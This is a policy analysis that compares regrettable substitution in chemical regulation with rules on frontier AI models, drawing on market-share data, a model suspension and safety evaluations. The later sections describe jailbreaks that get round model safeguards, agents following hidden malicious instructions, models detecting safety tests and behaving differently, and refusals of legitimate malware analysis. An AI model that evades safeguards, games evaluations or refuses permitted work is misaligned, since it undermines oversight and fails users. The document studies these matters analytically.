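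The applicant writes the analysis, though, and can keep selling its product if regulators accept that no suitable alternative exists. In 2016 the European Commission authorised several uses of two lead chromate pigments. Sweden objected that safer pigments were already on the market, and in 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the decision because the Commission had not properly established that alternatives were unavailable. Companies often know best what their products need, so excluding them would make assessments worse, but the case supports having someone else check their analyses.

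Dosunmu and colleagues criticise how companies are checked after they receive authorisation. Regulators generally have no contact with a company until about 18 months before its authorisation comes up for review, so they don't know whether it is following its plan to switch to an alternative. Makers of alternatives could challenge the company's claims but have little incentive to take part in consultations.

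California's Safer Consumer Products programme, which began in 2013, also leaves the assessment to companies. The state names a product that contains a worrying chemical, and its manufacturers must then compare alternatives, remove the chemical or stop selling the product in California. The comparison must consider wider effects such as greenhouse gas emissions. The National Research Council notes that the state also requires a plan for making the change and confirmation that the company has made it, which addresses the lack of follow-up under REACH.

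The programme has been slow. The first listing, which covered children's sleeping mats containing chlorinated tris or a related flame retardant, took effect in 2017. By the end of 2023 the state had listed fewer than ten combinations of product and chemical. A 2022 law lets officials rely on existing public studies in some cases instead of ordering a new assessment. That should speed up the programme, although older studies may not cover the newest substitutes.

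Under the US programme for ozone-depleting chemicals, called SNAP (Significant New Alternatives Policy), the government is responsible for comparing the alternatives. Since 1994 the EPA has listed substitutes as acceptable or unacceptable for particular uses. A company must notify the agency 90 days before it starts selling a new substitute, but it doesn't have to wait for a decision. The use of 1-bromopropane in workshops could therefore spread during the years the EPA spent reviewing it.

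SNAP's most criticised approvals are for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that replaced chlorofluorocarbons in many inhalers. In 1994 the EPA accepted HFC-134a as a replacement for the chlorofluorocarbon CFC-12 in car air conditioners. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Scientists had estimated its warming effect before the EPA accepted it, and in its 1993 climate plan the government had told the agency to limit such chemicals where better options existed.

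The switch was still an improvement, because CFC-12 warms the climate about eight times as much as HFC-134a and also destroys ozone. The programme did worse where a better alternative to HFCs existed. German companies were selling refrigerators cooled with hydrocarbons by 1993, but the EPA, concerned about flammability, did not accept hydrocarbons for American household refrigerators until 2011.

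The approvals were also hard to undo. When the EPA declared many uses of HFCs unacceptable in 2015, manufacturers sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the agency could not use SNAP to make companies replace HFCs if those companies had already stopped using ozone-depleting chemicals. Congress gave the EPA separate power to phase down HFCs in 2020, 26 years after the first approvals.

### Gaps in the data and in the methods

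Jacobs and colleagues compared 20 assessment frameworks published between 1990 and 2014. All covered hazard, performance and cost, and 18 covered exposure. But no specific hazard appeared in every framework, and almost half had no method for weighing the final trade-offs.

The order in which a company applies its criteria can change which product it chooses. Suppose the safest cleaner is slow and a faster one is somewhat more toxic. A company that starts by rejecting slow cleaners never considers the safest one, while a company that starts with a strict toxicity limit rejects the faster one. A company that weighs all the criteria at once could choose either. Igor Linkov, a risk scientist for the US Army, told Arnold (2016), in *The Right Tools for the Job*, that assessors may also have to decide between a little of a more dangerous chemical and a lot of a moderately dangerous one.

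Missing data are a harder problem, and few of the frameworks include guidance on handling them. Some give a chemical a worse score when information is missing, which counteracts the scrutiny penalty but can rule out a good new product. Others estimate a chemical's hazards from its structure, which carries the same risks as read-across.

Jacobs and colleagues also call for research into whether different frameworks lead to different choices, and whether those choices turn out well. There is good reason to think that comparing options is better than picking one blindly, but without that research there is little evidence about how much harm any particular procedure prevents.

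Dosunmu and colleagues (2026) focus on changes to the law. Their proposals are their own interpretation of 31 interviews and official documents, not a consensus among the interviewees.

The proposed hazard check before registration would sort chemicals into green, amber and red. Chemicals of moderate or high concern would get temporary registrations of perhaps two to five years, with limits on widespread use while testing continued. Regulators would also mark unreliable studies in the public database, because companies looking for substitutes might otherwise trust them. During an authorisation, regulators would hold regular progress meetings with the company.

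The proposal for temporary registrations is especially promising because it would limit the damage from a mistake without keeping every poorly studied chemical off the market. But regulators would need enough staff to follow up before each registration ran out. Flagging doubtful studies would be easier because it requires no new tests.

Dosunmu and colleagues would also require companies to state how well a chemical has to perform. "Flame retardant" is too vague, for example, because a regulator needs to know how long the material must resist ignition. Otherwise a company can reject an alternative for failing to meet a standard that the product never needed.

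### When waiting costs more than a bad choice

The EPA's work on HBCDD took just over three years, from its first meeting with partners in April 2011 to the final report in June 2014. Chemical suppliers were already selling the replacement polymer by then and foam makers were testing it, so the assessment may not have delayed the switch much. If a government had refused to act until the report was finished, much more HBCDD could have been produced in the meantime. *A Review of Distribution and Profiles of HBCD in Different Environmental Media* reports that annual production in China alone jumped to 20,000 tonnes after 2010.

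Waiting for an assessment reduces total harm if

$$N \times (h_r - h_a) > T \times (h_0 - h_r)$$

where $T$ is the length of the delay in years and $N$ is the number of years people use the replacement afterwards. The original does $h_0$ of harm a year, a replacement chosen in a rush is expected to do $h_r$, and one chosen after an assessment is expected to do $h_a$. The right side is the harm caused by keeping the original during the delay, and the left side is the harm avoided later by choosing better.

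In an invented example, a product injures 100 people a year, assessing the alternatives takes three years, and the replacement then chosen would injure 50 people a year.

| Expected injuries a year from the rushed choice | Extra injuries during the three-year delay | Time for the better choice to make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | 12 years |
| 75 | 75 | 3 years |
| 90 | 30 | 9 months |
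| 110 | None (30 fewer) | Immediate |

Delaying a restriction to find a slightly better replacement is rarely worthwhile if the likely one is already much safer than the original product. But if the likely replacement is about as harmful as the original, the benefits of even a slow assessment soon outweigh the harm from the delay.

The table is based on companies switching only once. If they can adopt the rushed choice now and replace it when the assessment is finished, then, leaving aside the expense of switching twice, acting at once is better whenever that choice is expected to be less harmful than the original. Waiting is therefore worse than a bad choice when the original is doing serious harm, the likely replacement is probably safer, and people can easily abandon it later. The case for waiting is stronger when a mistake would be hard to reverse, because the replacement is a persistent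 chemical, a factory may have bought new equipment, or a court may block a second restriction, as one did with HFCs.

Jacobs and colleagues warn that too much detail on any one part of an assessment may lead to inaction, and Dosunmu and colleagues warn against "paralysis by analysis". A regulator can reduce this risk by first announcing the date of a restriction and requiring companies to compare alternatives before then. Many companies may not start without a deadline. Dosunmu and colleagues cite a survey by the EU's chemicals agency in which nearly a fifth of companies said they had replaced a substance only after a restriction took effect.

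## Would burdens on frontier AI models move users to other models?

A rule on AI models can cause a regrettable substitution only if it reduces use of the models it covers and their users switch to other models instead of stopping. Critics of such rules expect both. The evidence suggests that few users would leave a model over a small extra cost. Withdrawing a model forces all its users to leave, but it is much less clear how many would choose the foreign or open-weight models that critics worry about.

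Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. Most are closed, meaning the developer controls the model and sells access to it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. A frontier model can also be open-weight. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented as an open model in July 2026, ranked third on a widely used index of ability.

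Critics mainly fear that burdens on American frontier models will benefit Chinese open-weight ones. After the US government restricted two American models in June 2026, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, said that much of the world would "likely, at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes the Chinese developer Z.ai as saying that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Z.ai had a competing model to promote, but it had a point, since no government or developer can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded.

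### The growth of Chinese models

Most of the data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through a single connection. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 but nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13% over the year. Use of open-weight models jumped when strong new ones came out, and the gains lasted.

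Open-weight models' share of use also fell at times. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-weight models from all countries rose from about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from the American company xAI, especially a cheap one for programming.

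The balance shifted much further in 2026, as Taboga's estimates show:

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four American companies' market share fell by almost two-thirds in six months, even though use of their closed models nearly tripled. If they had kept 62% of the market, they would have handled about 36 trillion tokens in the July week, 23 trillion more than they did. Much of the new use may exist only because Chinese models are cheap, so the companies didn't necessarily lose those 23 trillion tokens to competitors.

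Much of this shift came before the June restrictions. Chinese companies already had about two-thirds of the traffic in the first week of June, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on OpenRouter's data. American manufacturers also stopped using BPA in baby bottles before the government banned it.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that it carries about 2% of the world's AI tokens and say that it probably over-represents developers and other sophisticated users. The average OpenRouter account uses more than five models, and 70% of accounts use at least two providers. Demirer and colleagues also examined Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where more than half of firms used only one model in a given month and most of the others did over 90% of their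 work with a single model. OpenRouter's customers therefore probably switch more readily than most businesses.

Counting tokens also gives a lot of weight to cheap models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. On another marketplace, run by the software company Vercel, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June 2026 but received less than 4% of spending, according to Vercel (2026). Vercel reported that they reached 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending in July. Neither measure is ideal for estimating harm, since a single cyberattack could do more damage than millions of tokens of translation.

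### What a 2% cost would do

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models are 87% to 90% cheaper than closed models of equal measured ability, and the 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also gives a difference of about 90%. Customers who pay roughly ten times as much for a closed model must value something the ability index doesn't measure. Taboga suggests they are paying for reliability, tools built around the model and a supplier they can hold liable. By staying, they also avoid the work of moving their data, permissions and software connections to a new system.

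Suppose a safety law adds 2% to the cost of running a frontier model, and the developer passes all of it on to customers. In June 2026, Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens of output for Fable 5, its most capable public model, so the price would rise to $51. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a less capable Chinese model, cost $3.48. Fable 5's customers had already turned down a saving of about $46.50, so few would probably switch because the saving grew by a dollar.

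Elasticity is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues estimated a short-run elasticity of 1.11 when one of those hosts changes its price. This estimate doesn't measure switching between closed and open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity for the whole market to be smaller, because customers can change hosts without changing models. Part of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts.

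If $e$ is the elasticity, a 2% price rise reduces use by

$$1 - 1.02^{-e}$$

The table compares this loss with the effect of withdrawing the model altogether, using an illustrative assumption that 60% of the lost use moves to open-weight models.

| Change | Use the model loses | Original use that moves to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 2% price rise, elasticity 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 2% price rise, elasticity 1.11 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
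| 2% price rise, elasticity 5 | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Withdrawal | 100% | 60% |

Even if customers were several times as sensitive to price as the hosting estimate implies, withdrawal would shift more than ten times as much use as the 2% cost would. What happens when a government takes a model away is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under a law that requires testing or reporting.

A safety law may also benefit people who keep using the frontier model. Suppose the law makes the model 5% less harmful per use, and the elasticity is 1.11. Of every 1,000 uses, about 978 remain and 22 leave. If each use originally caused one unit of harm, the remaining uses now cause about 49 fewer units in total. Even if all 22 lost uses moved to open-weight models, those models would have to cause more than three times as much harm per use as the frontier model originally did to cancel out the benefit.

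Developers might not raise prices. Much of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on how many people use it, and companies that sell closed models rarely change a model's price after launch. A fixed cost would burden a small developer with few customers more heavily, and could lead it to delay or abandon a model. That would affect users much more than a 2% price rise.

Large savings can persuade some customers to move. Taboga cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude models to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But that saving was available without any new regulation. Customers may also respond more to price differences over several years than in the short run, as they rebuild their software and their contracts come up for renewal.

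### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The closest thing to an experiment on withdrawing a model began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

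The government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials said the workaround gave users the full hacking abilities of the underlying model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call gave no details and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

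Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, saying the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that withdrawing models for such a reason would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. In later tests, it found that every model it tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one attack demonstration Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if those tests were sound, users could still get that ability from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

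Observers also disagreed about why the government issued the order. Some saw it as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its technology was (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, but subscribers could use only part of their usual allowance on it.

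### Where the traffic went

*Quantitative Analysis* gives weekly shares of OpenRouter's traffic for eight companies. The "other Chinese companies" in the table are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi.

| Week | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Z.ai | Other Chinese companies | All five Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 10.5% | 3.4% | 0% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 0% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
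| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 7.3% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 59.1% | 65.8% |

After the week of the withdrawal, Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points and Z.ai's rose by 6.7. The blog post concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost, but the total Chinese share fell slightly, so Z.ai's gain could have come entirely from other Chinese companies. OpenAI gained 1.6 points, about half of Anthropic's loss. Weekly totals can't show which customers switched to which companies, but they give no sign of a general move from American to Chinese models during the suspension.

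The small fall in the total Chinese share may not be real. The eight companies' shares add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks but only about 95% in the last, so other sellers either gained customers or were missing from the earlier totals. The zeros for Z.ai also appear to omit its older model, GLM-5.1, which handled about 2% of the traffic at the start of June, according to the post's daily figures. Including it would raise the Chinese share in the first two weeks and make the fall larger.

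The effect of the suspension is hard to isolate, mainly because Z.ai released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, just after Fable 5 became unavailable. The blog post dates the announcement to 16 June, although Gordon reports that investors were already responding to the release on the 15th. The daily figures suggest that the new model mattered more than the suspension. From 13 to 15 June, when Fable 5 was already unavailable, Z.ai's traffic was between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual 63 billion. It rose to 262 billion on 16 June and 600 billion the next day. Some customers may have needed a few days to react, and the 13th and 14th were a weekend, but if the suspension alone had moved customers to Z.ai, traffic should have started rising before the 16th.

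New models can also gain users even when their rivals aren't restricted. The blog post cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that Chinese models' global market share rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's marketplace also rose from under 1% to 17% during May, before the June suspension, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026).

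Customers who lost Fable 5 could also go back to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading public model. They had had only about three days to get used to the new one. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of competitors' models barely changed. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were similarly close substitutes, most of the lost use probably stayed with Anthropic.

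Anthropic's total traffic is consistent with this. It fell only from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of the withdrawal to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, which was about a fifth more than in the week before Fable 5's release. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share of a growing market, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens that week, so the suspension may have reduced its traffic by up to roughly 1 trillion tokens. This is a rough estimate, because Fable 5 was available for only part of the week used as the baseline.

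The suspension therefore satisfies the first premise, that the rule constrains use, for the two models it covered. The second premise also seems to hold in its basic form, since total traffic rose from 29 trillion to 32 trillion tokens and there is no sign that many people stopped using AI. But a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is not the kind of shift that concerns critics of regulation. A better test would follow the accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June and see what each used next. OpenRouter keeps such records, and Borri and colleagues have analysed them, but only up to April 2026.

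A longer or broader suspension could have a much larger effect. If the government had withdrawn every advanced American model, customers could not have gone back to Opus 4.8 or switched to OpenAI. They would have had to use foreign models, open-weight models already in circulation or much weaker American ones.

Even then, the substitutes might not have had enough capacity at first. Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. Open-weight models are less vulnerable to this problem because other companies can host them. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter were each hosted by at least ten companies.

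### Refusals by the model

AI companies' own safeguards can also send users to other models. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, used a Chinese model to analyse malicious code after American ones refused. The refusals caused this switch, not a higher price or an export control.

For that job, the diversion share was 100%. The task was legitimate, because security staff have to examine malicious code to defend against it. The refusals did not prevent the analysis and may only have changed which model performed it. But a single case can't show how often refusals have this result. Some people with harmful intentions may give up after a refusal, and a count of those who switch models would miss them.

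Laws or official pressure could make such refusals more common. To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so the customer may still get an answer without leaving Anthropic. This should reduce switching if the older model can do the work and doesn't also refuse.

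### Delays

A delay leaves customers with the models they already have. An executive order signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Whether a delay moves users depends on how far behind the substitutes are. Gordon reports that DeepSeek estimated its own models were three to six months behind the best available. If a new American model arrives a month late, its lead over DeepSeek shrinks to two to five months, and a customer who needs the most capable model still has little reason to switch to a weaker one. A six-month delay could eliminate the lead.

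Many customers don't need the most capable model. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used the most capable models on average, while people translating text used much weaker ones. A month's wait for the next frontier model would hardly affect a translation service. It would matter more to a company selling programming tools. It would also matter more to the model's developer, because the most-used model on OpenRouter usually kept its lead for only a few months.

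### The fear of losing access

A temporary suspension can affect customers' choices even after it ends. When the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, the commerce secretary said it could impose them again. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. A company building a product meant to last several years might reasonably choose a weaker model that nobody can take away.

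This is the most plausible way for a short suspension to have a large effect, but the evidence so far is mainly what people said they might do. Some of them also had a commercial interest, such as the founder of a South Korean AI company who called for more self-reliance. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that it was too early to say how the controls would affect the spread of American technology.

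Later market figures are inconclusive. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens was 17.6% in late June and about 12% in Fortune's August report. Lost trust could explain the fall, but so could the release of Kimi K3 in July or the growth of cheap Chinese models, which had begun before the suspension. The two figures may also cover different sets of companies.

Fear of losing access probably depends more on how predictable a rule is than on how strict it is. A customer can plan for a 30-day review with published criteria much more easily than for an order that arrives at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and takes effect at once. Customers can also protect themselves without choosing a Chinese model, for example by keeping a second American supplier ready. Gordon reports that Japan, one of the countries where organisations had been given access to Mythos, suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen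 its cybersecurity.

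## Are the alternatives less evaluated, and more dangerous?

A model can be less tested than its rivals without having weaker safeguards, and it can have weaker safeguards without doing more harm. Critics of rules on frontier models often conflate these claims, but the third premise is only about harm. There is strong evidence that the leading Chinese open-weight models have weaker safeguards. But outsiders test these models more than critics tend to suggest, and whether the models do more harm per use depends mostly on who is using them.

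### What developers publish

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with results on coding but none on hacking ability, safeguards or agent security, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government. Agent security is a model's resistance to hidden instructions, such as a line in an email that tells an AI assistant to forward the user's passwords. The coding results Z.ai published seem to overstate the model's ability. They placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test.

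The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compares nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded the companies out of 4.3, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Score | Published a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
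| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | No | No |

An American, a Chinese and a European company received the three lowest scores, all failing grades. A customer who switched from xAI's closed models to Z.ai's open-weight ones would have moved to a company with a better grade. But all four companies without a safety framework, three of them Chinese, also failed on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities.

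The leading companies had gaps too. None of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, so it is hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. The index does not cover Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

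Z.ai published more about its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it released two hacking scores for the model and held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

### What outsiders test

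Regulators took years to examine BPS and the successors to PentaBDE, but CAISI published its 21-page report on GLM-5.2 within weeks of the model's release. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Private evaluators have tested the same models. The security company Irregular, for example, ran its own copy of Kimi K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

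Outsiders can evaluate these models partly because the weights are public. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without needing Z.ai's permission. Anzen Research, a small group that audited Kimi K3, published all its logs and settings so that others could repeat the work. Outsiders who study a closed model usually depend on the access its developer gives them.

Chinese institutions also run tests. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the state research institute CAICT assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. But CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models, so they are of little use to a customer choosing between them. Academics have compared American and Chinese models more openly. *A Safety Report*, a study by Ma, Wang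 and colleagues led from Fudan University in Shanghai, evaluated GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro alongside models from Alibaba and ByteDance.

Outside tests of Chinese models focus mostly on hacking. Anzen Research pointed out that Kimi K3 came with a government assessment of its capabilities but no audit of whether it would pursue harmful aims of its own. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, as one of the few independent groups that systematically run such tests on Chinese models.

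Neo Research also found that models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, which makes a good result less reassuring. On its measure of this tendency, Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM-5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%. This is a reason to distrust safety tests in general, including those of closed models such as Claude.

The claim that the alternatives are less evaluated therefore holds for the evaluations their developers publish, and for risks other than hacking. It is much weaker for the hacking abilities of the few open-weight models most customers would consider.

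### Safeguards

CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones. No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded against it, and it withstood tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models.

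That is a large improvement on the Chinese models of a year earlier. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. When tested with a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

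Kimi K3's safeguards did worse than GLM-5.2's mixed record might suggest. UK AISI and CAISI found that the model attempted every offensive task they set, despite its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 similarly refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the charity SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete the test.

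These results also overstate the protection that an open-weight model offers. A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, ban abusive accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. None of these measures apply to someone who runs a downloaded copy. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also notes that the refusals trained into the model are often easy to reverse.

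Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers of closed models can fix such weaknesses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

Z.ai said it had added several new protections to GLM-5.3, including training to reject malicious tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple methods defeated these protections most of the time in simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent group should repeat the comparison. But the finding fits what the two governments saw in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

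### How far behind the substitutes are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the first public closed model to reach each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in May that the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average.

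The gap may be larger than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months when the questions were public but by 8 to 10 months when they were private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind closed models. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

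### When a weaker model does less damage

A model that refuses nothing can help an attacker only with what it is able to do. When UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to write attacks on 41 known flaws in browser software, it never gained the ability to run any program on the victim's computer, which is the most serious result. The best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated break-in at a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5.

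The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary users get those models with the safeguards on, so a fair comparison has to include both ability and refusals. An open-weight model that refuses nothing is the more useful one to an attacker if

$$s_o > p \times s_f$$

where $s_o$ is its success rate, $s_f$ is the frontier model's success rate without safeguards, and $p$ is the share of attempts that get past the frontier model's safeguards.

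Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated break-in once in ten attempts, and the best closed model did so seven times in ten. Kimi K3 therefore succeeded about 14% as often, so an attacker would do better with it if the closed model's safeguards stop more than about 86% of attempts. That threshold is very uncertain because it rests on a single Kimi K3 success, but safeguards that good are plausible, given how consistently Claude refused SaferAI's tasks. For the browser attacks, even a closed model that blocks 99% of attempts would be more dangerous than Kimi K3, which never achieved full control.

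An open-weight model is therefore likely to do more harm through easy attacks, which both models can carry out, and less through attacks that are hard even for the best models. The weaker model gains from cheap repeated attempts. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that a long run in the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Claude Opus. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

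The boundary between easy and hard attacks also moves quickly. In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the browser test, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April. The set-ups may have differed, but a downloadable model came close to that score about four months later. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Mythos 5 was still well ahead, at 78% on the browser test, but people are still at risk if the weaker model can already break into their browser.

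### Are developers who publish more judged more harshly?

In the Future of Life Institute's index, every AI company that answered the survey scored higher than every company that didn't, although Z.ai beat Alibaba by only 0.01. This is the opposite of the pattern in chemicals, where the scrutiny penalty favours untested products. The index gives some credit for answering, and companies with better practices have more to report, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. But the reviewers mostly treated missing evidence as a failing, while regulators of chemicals have often treated it as a sign of safety.

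The index shows some signs of penalising more open companies. Several companies had sought military work, including xAI and Mistral, but the reviewers explicitly counted it against only Anthropic. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development. DeepSeek had published no framework, so it had no such promise to weaken. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to assess at the less open companies, while others noted that there were no reported incidents either. These differences were not enough to put a secretive company ahead of an open one.

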